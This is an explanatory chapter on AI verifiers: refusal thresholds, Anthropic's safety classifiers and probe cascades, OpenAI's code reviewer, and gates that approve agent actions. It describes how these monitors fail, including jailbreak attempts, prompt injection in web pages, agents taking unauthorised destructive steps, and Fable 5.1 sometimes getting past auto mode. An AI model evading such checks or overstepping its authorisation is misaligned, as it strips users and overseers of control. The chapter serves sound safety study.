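Suppose releasing a harmful output causes a loss of 100, and blocking a harmless one causes a loss of 5. If the chance of harm is *q*, the expected loss is 100*q* from releasing the output and 5(1 − *q*) from blocking it. Blocking has the lower expected loss once *q* exceeds 5/105, or about 4.8%. In general, the threshold is *C*/(*C* + *L*), where *C* is the loss from blocking a harmless output and *L* is the loss from releasing a harmful one.

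If a person who always judges correctly can also review outputs, at a cost of 2 per case, the cheapest policy is to release outputs with less than a 2% chance of harm, block those above 60%, and send the rest to the person.

### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its gate flags 95% of the harmful requests and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. The gate then flags 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 9% of its flags are correct.

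Better detection would hardly change the share of flags that are correct. If the gate caught all 100 harmful requests, that share would be 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to 49%.

The gate raises between 10 and 11 false alarms for each harmful request it catches, so blocking every flagged request is worthwhile only if a miss is at least that many times as harmful as a false alarm. That is clearly true for help with a chemical weapon but probably not for mild rudeness.

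The gate could instead send the requests it flags to human reviewers. At two minutes per request, they would need about 37 hours to check the 1,095 flagged requests, compared with 33,000 hours for the full million.

### Declining to answer

The cost rule assumes that the gate's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of the answers given a 10% chance of being wrong, 10% really are wrong. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* explains why calibration is not enough for a system that abstains. Such a system needs confidence scores that rank right answers above wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model instead reports 90% for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one, a threshold of 85% separates them perfectly, even though the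 model is badly calibrated.

The paper therefore trains generators to rank their own answers. The training program sorts each batch of answers by the generator's stated confidence. In a batch of four, the most confident answer earns a reward of 2.08 if it is right and −2.08 if it is wrong, while the least confident earns 0.25 or −0.25.

A test of this method used medical exam questions and small models that answered 57% to 59% of them correctly. A confidence threshold was chosen on half of the questions, with a target of 75% accuracy. On the other half, the model trained to rank its answers got 78.9% right, but it answered only 38 of 1,273 questions (3%). A model trained for calibration answered 18 questions and missed the target. A model trained only to be correct assigned such high confidence to all its answers that no threshold reached 75%.

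The arithmetic system of Uesato and colleagues had to abstain on a much smaller share of questions because it was already right most of the time. A stronger generator would also answer more of the medical questions at the same target.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI's code reviewer comments on proposed changes to software, and the author of the change decides whether to revise it. Each comment takes up someone's time, so Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make only comments with a high expected value:

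P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. The comment saves time on average when the probability that it is correct exceeds (10 + 20)/(*S* + 20), where *S* is the number of minutes saved by catching a real problem.

| Problem | Minutes saved | Comment if the probability exceeds |
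|---|---|---|
| Typo in private notes | 1 | never worth it |
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 37.5% |
| Bug that would halt a launch | 1,000 | 2.9% |

The reviewer should therefore report a possible disaster even when it is probably mistaken, but not a typo it is certain about.

Trębacz and colleagues put precision ahead of recall, accepting that the reviewer would find a modestly smaller share of real problems in return for fewer false alarms. They argue that developers stop using a safeguard that is slow or noisy. Users can change the balance with written instructions, asking for every possible finding in one project and only critical bugs in another.

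Most earlier automated reviewers were given only the changed lines and perhaps some of the surrounding code. This is fast, but a change that looks correct by itself can still break other code that depends on it. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to a project's whole code repository and let it run the code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further.

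Experienced engineers judged the comments in this comparison, which used recent changes to popular open-source projects. Even they found it hard to assess comments on code they did not maintain. In a talk about the project, Trębacz describes dismissing several comments on her own code, then finding after an hour's investigation that the reviewer was right.

Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of developers' reactions to the comments were positive. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by the cloud version of Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a revision, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people.

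These percentages are only a rough guide to precision. An author may ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor, or follow a wrong one because that is easier than arguing. If every revision meant that the comment was correct, 46% would be above the 37.5% break-even for an ordinary bug. But the break-even rule applies to each comment separately, and an average above it could still include many comments that weren't worth making.

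Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation the reviewer could use, testing it on problems that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms. But as the computation limit was lowered, recall dropped faster on code written by the model than on code written by people, so a developer who sets the limit by testing on human code could set it too low for an agent's code.

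The test set contains only known problems. If the reviewer uses a larger budget to find a new bug, the finding does not count toward its score, and someone has to check by hand whether it is right. Since an earlier model found the original problems, the set probably lacks the kinds of bug that such models miss. The measured recall may therefore be higher than the recall on all serious bugs.

The same break-even rule explains why Trębacz and colleagues don't use one verifier for both training and review. In training, no one has to read the verifier's objections, and a false alarm spoils one attempt out of many. With the reading effort and the harm from a false alarm both close to zero, the break-even probability is also close to zero, so the verifier should object to almost anything suspicious. False alarms still slow learning, but Rad and colleagues found in experiments that false accepts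 did more harm.

A training verifier can use extra details about the task to enforce instructions precisely, while a deployed verifier often has to guess what the developer intended from incomplete specifications. A generator trained too hard against an oversensitive verifier might learn to write overcautious or stylised code, which would frustrate users and make review at deployment less useful.

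### Safety classifiers

A code reviewer can leave the final decision to the author, but a verifier can't leave it to a user who may be the source of the danger, such as someone asking for help making a chemical weapon. For such requests, developers use safety classifiers, which are verifiers trained to recognise and stop prohibited content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes examples of both kinds, and other programs rephrase and translate them. The developers train one classifier on requests and another on answers. The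 second updates its score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

In an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts, no tester got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted content and chose new thresholds. They set limits on false alarms for several sets of harmless requests, rather than assigning a numerical value to the harm of a chemical attack. For instance, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate on one set of longer conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points. They then searched for the thresholds that caught the most attacks within these limits.

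The new version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked 95% of a varied set of attacks, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A version with a broader constitution refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the refusal rate depends heavily on how much the developer wants to forbid.

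A gate that sometimes fails can still prevent a harm that takes many steps. If an attacker needs detailed answers at ten steps and has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation, based on their most successful tester, to argue that imperfect classifiers could greatly reduce the risk. But real steps are not independent, and an attacker may be able to work out some of them without the model.

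A classifier's effectiveness also depends on the software around it. During testing, an error in that software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### How a cheap first stage lowers the cost

Running a capable classifier on every request wastes compute when nearly all requests are harmless. A cascade instead runs a classifier that uses little compute on every request, and a more capable one only on the requests the first one flags. The first classifier can be oversensitive, since a false alarm leads to a second check, not a refusal. But it must catch nearly all the harmful requests, because the second classifier doesn't check the ones it misses.

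In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built Anthropic's successor system. They first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. This classifier found more attacks but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it that used about a third as much compute per request. The smaller classifier passed about 10% of traffic on to the larger one, so the two together used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the larger one on everything.

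Most of the remaining computation came from the first stage, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced that stage with a linear probe. As Claude generates an answer, it produces large sets of internal numbers called activations. The probe computes a weighted sum of these, using learned weights, to get a score for harm. This takes almost no extra computation because Claude produces the activations anyway. For an open model of moderate size, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, which cut computation from 0.43 to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction.

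A single high score from the probe can permanently stop an answer, so in training the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens to smooth out isolated spikes. They had labels only for whole conversations, but a harmful conversation can begin harmlessly. To avoid teaching the probe to flag harmless openings, they gave most weight to the points where it most strongly predicted harm.

When the probe flags a conversation, the final score combines the probe's score, weighted 55%, with the larger classifier's score, weighted 45%. The combination did better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. Combining two separate classifiers helped less because their mistakes were more similar.

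The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
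| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final design adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, and reports an 87% drop in refusals from the 0.38% rate published in 2025. Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design, refusals fell by about a third. The evidence for the cost savings is much clearer than the evidence for differences in security among the last three designs, which rests on only eight discovered vulnerabilities.

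Of every million requests in the trial on real traffic, the probe would flag about 55,000 for further checking, and the system would refuse about 500. More than 99% of the flagged requests would therefore go through. The trial did not establish how many of the 500 refusals were correct.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

Refusing a flagged request leaves a user who meant no harm without an answer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer most flagged requests instead. The switch occurred when a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, and the system told the user about it. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

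The threshold can be stricter when a false alarm does less harm. In the earlier example, blocking a harmless request caused a loss of 5, and the threshold was 4.8%. If a flagged request goes to a weaker model instead of being blocked, and that model's answer is worth 80% as much to the user, a false alarm causes a loss of only 1 and the threshold drops to about 1%. This assumes that the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help.

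Anthropic set the thresholds for Fable 5's classifiers low. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than earlier models. After Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards, Anthropic trained another classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

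Anthropic later reduced the false alarms. For biology, it rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced switches to the weaker model on biology requests by about 85%. For cybersecurity, *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per coding session. Part of that decrease came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, so fewer interventions don't always mean that a classifier has become more accurate.

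The gates still often block professional biologists and security researchers, because their legitimate work resembles what the classifiers are meant to detect. Anthropic gives some vetted users a version with looser safeguards. This makes sense under the cost rule, because a suspicious request from a vetted researcher is less likely to be harmful, and blocking it does more harm.

Anthropic blocks some requests without offering a substitute answer, such as attempts to extract Fable's reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also at first limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research without telling users, but dropped the policy after a backlash from researchers and developers. A hidden gate makes false alarms harder to correct because users can't complain about a restriction they don't know about, and may blame the model or their own instructions for the poor result.

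### Approving an agent's actions

An agent can do damage before anyone reads its answer, so a verifier has to check each risky step before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, many stopped reading them carefully, and some switched them off. In auto mode, a verifier handles these requests instead of the user.

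In auto mode, most actions never reach the verifier. The agent can always read files and edit those within the project, where the user can easily undo a change. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to the verifier, a language model that judges whether the user authorised them. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete copies of the code on a shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

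The verifier is given the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could sway the verifier toward approval, and the contents of files and web pages because they may contain planted instructions. In tests, the verifier did worse when it was given this material. But without it, the verifier sometimes can't determine where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job to cancel.

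As with the safety classifiers, there are two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model evaluates the action again, this time reasoning before it gives a verdict.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
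| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first had stopped. Suppose 100 of every million actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would stop 93 of them, along with about 85,000 harmless actions. Both stages together would stop 83 dangerous actions and 4,000 harmless ones. Using only the first stage would be worthwhile if missing a dangerous action did roughly 8,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true for a command that can erase a company's database, but not for most of an agent's work.

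The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the verifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

Even at a low rate, false alarms add up over a long session. At 0.4% per action, an agent that submits 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. Auto mode therefore lets the session continue after a block and gives the agent the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, it hands control to the user, or stops the agent if no user is present.

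Auto mode became the default in Claude Code for most individual users in August 2026. Anthropic justified the change with a study that compared auto mode with human approval by 1,053 paid testers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In each session, Anthropic replaced an ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Only six testers refused a command that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised auto mode's detection rate by less than one percentage point.

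The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and people may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is consistent with the test results, but people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work.

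More context helped this verifier, as it had helped OpenAI's code reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. Anthropic then gave the verifier more information, such as whether a repository was public and whether a command would destroy unsaved work, and the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

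OpenAI has a similar system for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions in the user's place. The agent reviews only actions that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex runs. OpenAI warns in its *Auto-review* documentation that the system is "not a deterministic security guarantee" and recommends combining it with a well-designed sandbox and other monitoring.

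Anthropic commissioned a test of two gates, its own auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review, against instructions hidden in web pages and other material that agents read. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the hidden instructions in 19.0% of attempts without Auto-review and 5.8% with it. The Claude models did so in 0.09% of attempts without auto mode and in none with it, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, which could change its result.

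Gates can be evaded, and Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 itself can still sometimes get past auto mode.

### Trusting a clean verdict

A gate can also make people less careful. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 proposed code changes contain a serious bug, and a careful person catches half of them. Without an automated reviewer, 50 bugs get through. Adding a reviewer that independently catches 60% would reduce this to 20 if the person kept checking as carefully as before. If the person instead accepted every change the reviewer passed, 40 bugs would get through. If the reviewer caught only 40% and the person still accepted every change it passed, 60 would get through, more than with no reviewer.

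Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, and Trębacz reports that some developers have already begun to rely on the reviewer as proof that code is safe. Bugs have not increased so far, and OpenAI has seen fewer accepted changes that later needed a fix, although it gives no figures.

The testers' 13.6% detection rate suggests that asking people to approve everything is a poor alternative. People pay more attention to some decisions than to others. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a command or take a similar step, but 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

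## How a verifier's errors limit what repeated sampling can achieve

When a verifier rejects an answer, the system can have the generator try again until an answer passes. With enough attempts, the generator will often produce a correct answer. But the verifier may also accept a wrong one, and more attempts don't make its judgments more reliable.

### Deriving the limit

Let *p* again be the probability that the generator is right, *t* the verifier's true-accept rate and *f* its false-accept rate. The verifier accepts an answer with probability

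*s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

and, by the precision formula in the first section, an accepted answer is correct with probability *tp*/*s*.

Now let the system draw *N* candidates and return a random one of those that pass. At least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*, so the system returns a correct answer with probability

(*tp*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

Iyengar proves this formula, which counts it as a failure if no attempt passes the verifier. More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1 but leave the first unchanged, so the probability of success can never exceed *tp*/*s*, the precision ceiling.

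With *p* = 0.3, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the verifier accepts 34% of answers, 27% correct and 7% wrong. The ceiling is 27/34, or about 79%.

| Attempts | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 7% | 66% | 30% |
| 5 | 69% | 18% | 13% | 83% |
| 10 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 97% |
| 20 | 79% | 21% | 0% | over 99% |

With ten attempts, the candidates include a correct answer 97% of the time, but the system returns a correct answer only 78% of the time. It also returns a wrong answer three times as often as with a single attempt, because it declines to answer less often.

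The system can stop at the first answer that passes, because that answer is as likely to be correct as one chosen at random from all that pass. This takes 1/*s* attempts on average, or about three in the example. Mukherjee and colleagues reach the same ceiling by calculating how far this procedure falls short of one with a perfect verifier. The shortfall is (1 − *p*)(1 − *p*(*t* − *f*)/*s*), or 21% here.

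The ceiling is easier to reason about in odds. Before checking, the odds that an answer is correct are *p* to 1 − *p*. Acceptance multiplies these odds by *t*/*f*, the true-accept rate divided by the false-accept rate. In the example, this turns 3 to 7 into 27 to 7. Accepting every correct answer would raise the ceiling from 79% to only 81%, while halving the false-accept rate would raise it to 89%.

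The derivation assumes that attempts at a problem are independent and that *p*, *t* and *f* are the same for every attempt. This fails if, for example, the generator revises an earlier answer instead of starting afresh. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) found almost no dependence between separate attempts at the same problem. But the rates differ between problems, so a developer has to apply the formula to each problem and average the results.

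### Early evidence from programming tests

In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues measured the limit on what repeated sampling can achieve with unit tests as the verifier. They used two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the verifier, and a program counted as correct only if it also passed a much larger set of hidden tests. In one exercise, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program returned them but cut off any decimals, and it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

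Models that were less accurate on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. Some weaker models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy however many programs they generated. Much of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct. The wrong programs that passed were also less readable than correct ones and more often ignored instructions about naming and comments.

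Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to wrong programs, which favours making few attempts. They explain why with a model of Llama 3.1 8B's performance on HumanEval. They divide the exercises into easy ones (58%), which the generator solves on 87% of attempts, and hard ones (42%), which it solves on 13%. In this model, the tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones, and the generator keeps trying until a program passes.

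On the first attempt, 84% of the programs that pass are correct. Most easy exercises then drop out, so 83% of those left for the second attempt are hard, and the share of passing programs that are correct falls to 58%. On the third attempt, it falls to 42%.

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while more than half of the programs that pass are correct, and two attempts are best. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, the required share rises to two thirds and one attempt is best. At ten times the harm, the required share is 91% and it is best to make no attempts. This holds even if computing power is free. In the experiments, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, five attempts or fewer were best for all four models tested.

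The same effect appears in mathematics. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) had human experts recheck answers that a verifier had accepted. The more attempts a problem had needed before one passed, the more often the accepted answer was wrong, and language-model judges underestimated how often accepted answers were wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. Then 4% of the accepted answers are wrong if one attempt in five passes, and about half are wrong if one in fifty passes.

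### Stronger generators and the same tests

Iyengar reanalysed the programming results in 2026 and found that wrong programs from stronger models passed the original tests more often. On HumanEval, the false-accept rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, false-accept rate and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.97. Ten models tested on MBPP showed the same pattern.

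This is compatible with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 2% of its wrong programs, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 30% of its wrong programs. If every correct program passes, 15% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs even though a larger share of them pass.

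Verifiers that give scores seem to accept more wrong answers from a larger generator mainly because of calibration. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored the answers that two sizes of Llama 3.1 gave to 500 competition problems. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger generator's wrong answers more often. When the threshold was reset for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, which is what chance would produce. A developer can therefore adjust a reward model's threshold when the generator changes, but a pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust. The comparison involves only two generators, both from 2024.

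### Why real gains fall below the formula

The formula gives too optimistic a result when it uses a generator's average accuracy, because some problems are much harder than others. Suppose the generator is right 55% of the time on half the problems and 5% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 30%, and with the same verifier it still succeeds on 27% of single attempts. But the ceiling is 92% on the easy problems and 32% on the hard ones, for an average of 62% instead of 79%. With ten attempts, coverage is 70% instead of 97%, and success is 58% instead of 78%. Bay and Yearick prove that for any given average accuracy, differences in difficulty always reduce coverage when there are several attempts.

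*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the loss at known error rates. A small model answered 512 school arithmetic questions 32 times each and was right 20.9% of the time. The researchers reversed a share of an exact checker's verdicts at random, then used the altered verdicts to choose among the answers. The last column gives the formula's result for the average accuracy.

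| Verdicts reversed | Correct answers chosen | Formula with average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 53.1% | 70% |
| 30% | 28.7% | 38% |
| 50% | 21.1% | 21% |

Majority voting chose correctly 45.5% of the time, beating the checker with 30% of its verdicts reversed but not the one with 10% reversed.

As the number of attempts grows, voting converges on the generator's most common answer, so its accuracy is limited to the share of problems for which that answer is right. If the eight answers to the problem about Tim's subscriptions were typical of the generator, a thousand attempts would only make voting more likely to return 42.

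Adding a second generator helps only if it does better on the problems the first one still fails, and models tend to fail on the same problems. On 128 competition problems, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. On 38 of the problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two added 1.6 points to the success rate, compared with the roughly 5 points it would have added if their failures had been independent. Agents also share failures: all 175 systems submitted to the benchmark SWE-bench Verified failed on the same 26 of its 500 real software issues.

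Judges' shared mistakes also reduce the gains. When eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to competition problems, at least six of them accepted the same wrong answer in a third of cases. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

A formula from survey sampling converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are worth

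*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli's judges had a correlation of 0.39, which is why the nine were worth only about two votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than 1/0.39, or 2.6.

### When more judges lower precision

A majority vote among judges strengthens whatever most of them believe, including their shared mistakes. Let *T*₁ and *F*₁ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that one judge accepts, and *T*ₖ and *F*ₖ the shares that a majority of *k* judges accepts. Acceptance multiplies the odds of being correct by *T*/*F*, so Iyengar's condition for the vote to lower the precision ceiling is

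*F*ₖ/*F*₁ > *T*ₖ/*T*₁

In words, voting must increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers each fool three quarters of the judges, and the other 40% each fool one judge in twenty. A single judge accepts 47% of the wrong answers on average, but a large panel voting by majority accepts 60%, because every answer in the first group fools most of the panel. If all the judges accept the same 90% of correct answers, the panel also accepts 90%, so for a generator that is right 40% of the time, the ceiling drops from 56% with a single judge to 50% with the panel.

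If 60% of the judges instead accept any given correct answer, a large panel accepts all the correct answers, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%. The panel still accepts more wrong answers than one judge would, but the gain in correct answers is larger.

Real judges met the condition on competition mathematics, though the harm was slight. Iyengar compared one verdict with a majority of nine, each from a judge picked at random from a pool of eight. The majority accepted 5% more of the wrong answers and 3% more of the correct ones. It lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling stayed at about 72% and success changed by at most 0.3 points, so the extra verdicts mainly wasted computing power.

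On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones, and success with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points. Whether a panel helps therefore depends on the task.

### Random choice or top score

Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest verifier score instead of a random one that the verifier accepts. As the number of candidates grows, its success rate approaches the fraction of the highest-scoring answers that are correct, which can be higher or lower than the fraction for all accepted answers.

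Suppose a verifier accepts 27 correct and 7 wrong answers in every hundred, as before, and gives five of these 34 the highest possible score. If all five are correct, the success rate of best-of-N approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows. If three of the five are wrong, it approaches 40%. In both cases, choosing at random among the accepted answers approaches 79%. The better selection method therefore depends on the share of top-scoring answers that are correct, which the verifier's overall accuracy does not measure.

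Iyengar found that choosing the answer with the top combined score from many verifiers gave 86% to 93% success on the competition problems, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, choosing by the same scores gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from using a single verdict per answer.

Best-of-N also always returns an answer. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent resolved 32.5% of issues with a single attempt and no verifier. Adding a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. With 16 attempts, choosing the top-scoring one beat the best of three fixed thresholds by 4.4 points. These comparisons treat returning nothing as no better than returning a wrong answer, which favours best-of-N. Where a wrong answer is worse than none, a developer can return the top-scoring answer only if it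 passes a threshold.

### Combining weak verifiers

Combining several verifiers can raise the limit on what repeated sampling achieves. Averaging their scores gives an inaccurate verifier as much influence as an accurate one, so Weaver, the method introduced in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, weights each verifier by an estimate of its accuracy.

Suppose a generator is right 30% of the time. Verifier A accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, while verifier B accepts 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. An acceptance by A multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 9, and a rejection divides them by 9. An acceptance by B multiplies the odds by only 1.4, and a rejection multiplies them by 0.6. If the verifiers' errors are independent, an answer that only A accepts is correct with probability 70%, and one that only B accepts is correct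 with probability 6%. Averaging the two verdicts would give both answers the same score.

A developer rarely has enough labelled answers to measure each verifier's acceptance rates, so Weaver estimates them from how often the verifiers agree. If errors are independent, two verifiers both accept an answer with probability

*p* *t*₁*t*₂ + (1 − *p*) *f*₁*f*₂

Each pair of verifiers gives one such equation, and with enough verifiers a program can solve for the unknown rates. Weaver also turns all scores into accept-or-reject verdicts and drops uninformative verifiers. It needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate *p*.

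FUSE, a method from Lee and colleagues, combines verifiers without labels. It assumes that most of the verifiers are better than chance. Because real verifiers' errors are correlated, FUSE first adjusts each verifier's threshold to make the verdicts look as independent as possible. It then estimates the verifiers' accuracy and learns how to combine their scores. An older label-free method that assumes full independence did worse than plain averaging in 7 of 10 settings.

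Lee and colleagues compared the methods on the answers and scores collected for Weaver. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct answer from 100 candidates. Weaver had labels for 5% of the questions, and the researchers used the answer key to find the best single verifier.

| Generator and questions | One attempt | Majority vote | Best verifier | Plain average | Weaver | FUSE | Coverage |
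|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, competition maths | 78.0 | 82.4 | 87.2 | 92.4 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 98.6 |
| Llama 70B, GPQA Diamond | 42.3 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 75.3 |
| Llama 8B, competition maths | 49.9 | 69.6 | 82.8 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 83.9 | 99.2 |
| Llama 8B, GPQA Diamond | 28.3 | 32.3 | 40.6 | 38.4 | 46.5 | 42.7 | 95.0 |

(The Weaver paper gives 72.1% for the larger model on GPQA Diamond. Lee and colleagues obtained 64.1% with its published code and attribute the difference to a typo.)

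Combining verifiers closed about two thirds or more of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and coverage for the larger generator, and about a quarter of it for the smaller one on GPQA Diamond. Part of the remaining gap is misleading because GPQA Diamond's questions have four options. A model that guesses 100 times will almost always pick the right one at least once, and no verifier can identify a lucky guess by its reasoning.

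The gains were much smaller on harder questions. Lee and colleagues took 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and drew 50 answers to each from Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They kept only questions with at least one correct answer among the 50, so a perfect verifier would have scored 100%. A single attempt scored 52.1%, while FUSE with seven verifiers scored 54.3% and Weaver 51.2%. FUSE's gain of 2.2 points could be partly due to chance.

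Results were better on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad's shortlist, although most of the nine verifiers were only slightly better than chance. A smaller generator scored 53.3% with a single attempt, 59.7% when the best verifier chose among its attempts, and 63.8% when either FUSE or a plain average of the verifiers was used to choose. These verifiers' errors were nearly independent, whereas the stronger verifiers on Humanity's Last Exam tended to err together. The two tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that developers should look for verifiers that make different errors, not just the most accurate ones.

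Running one verifier repeatedly averages out random variation in its verdicts but leaves its consistent mistakes in place. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* found that adding verifiers helped more than collecting extra scores from each, but the gains shrank as the added verifiers repeated one another's errors.

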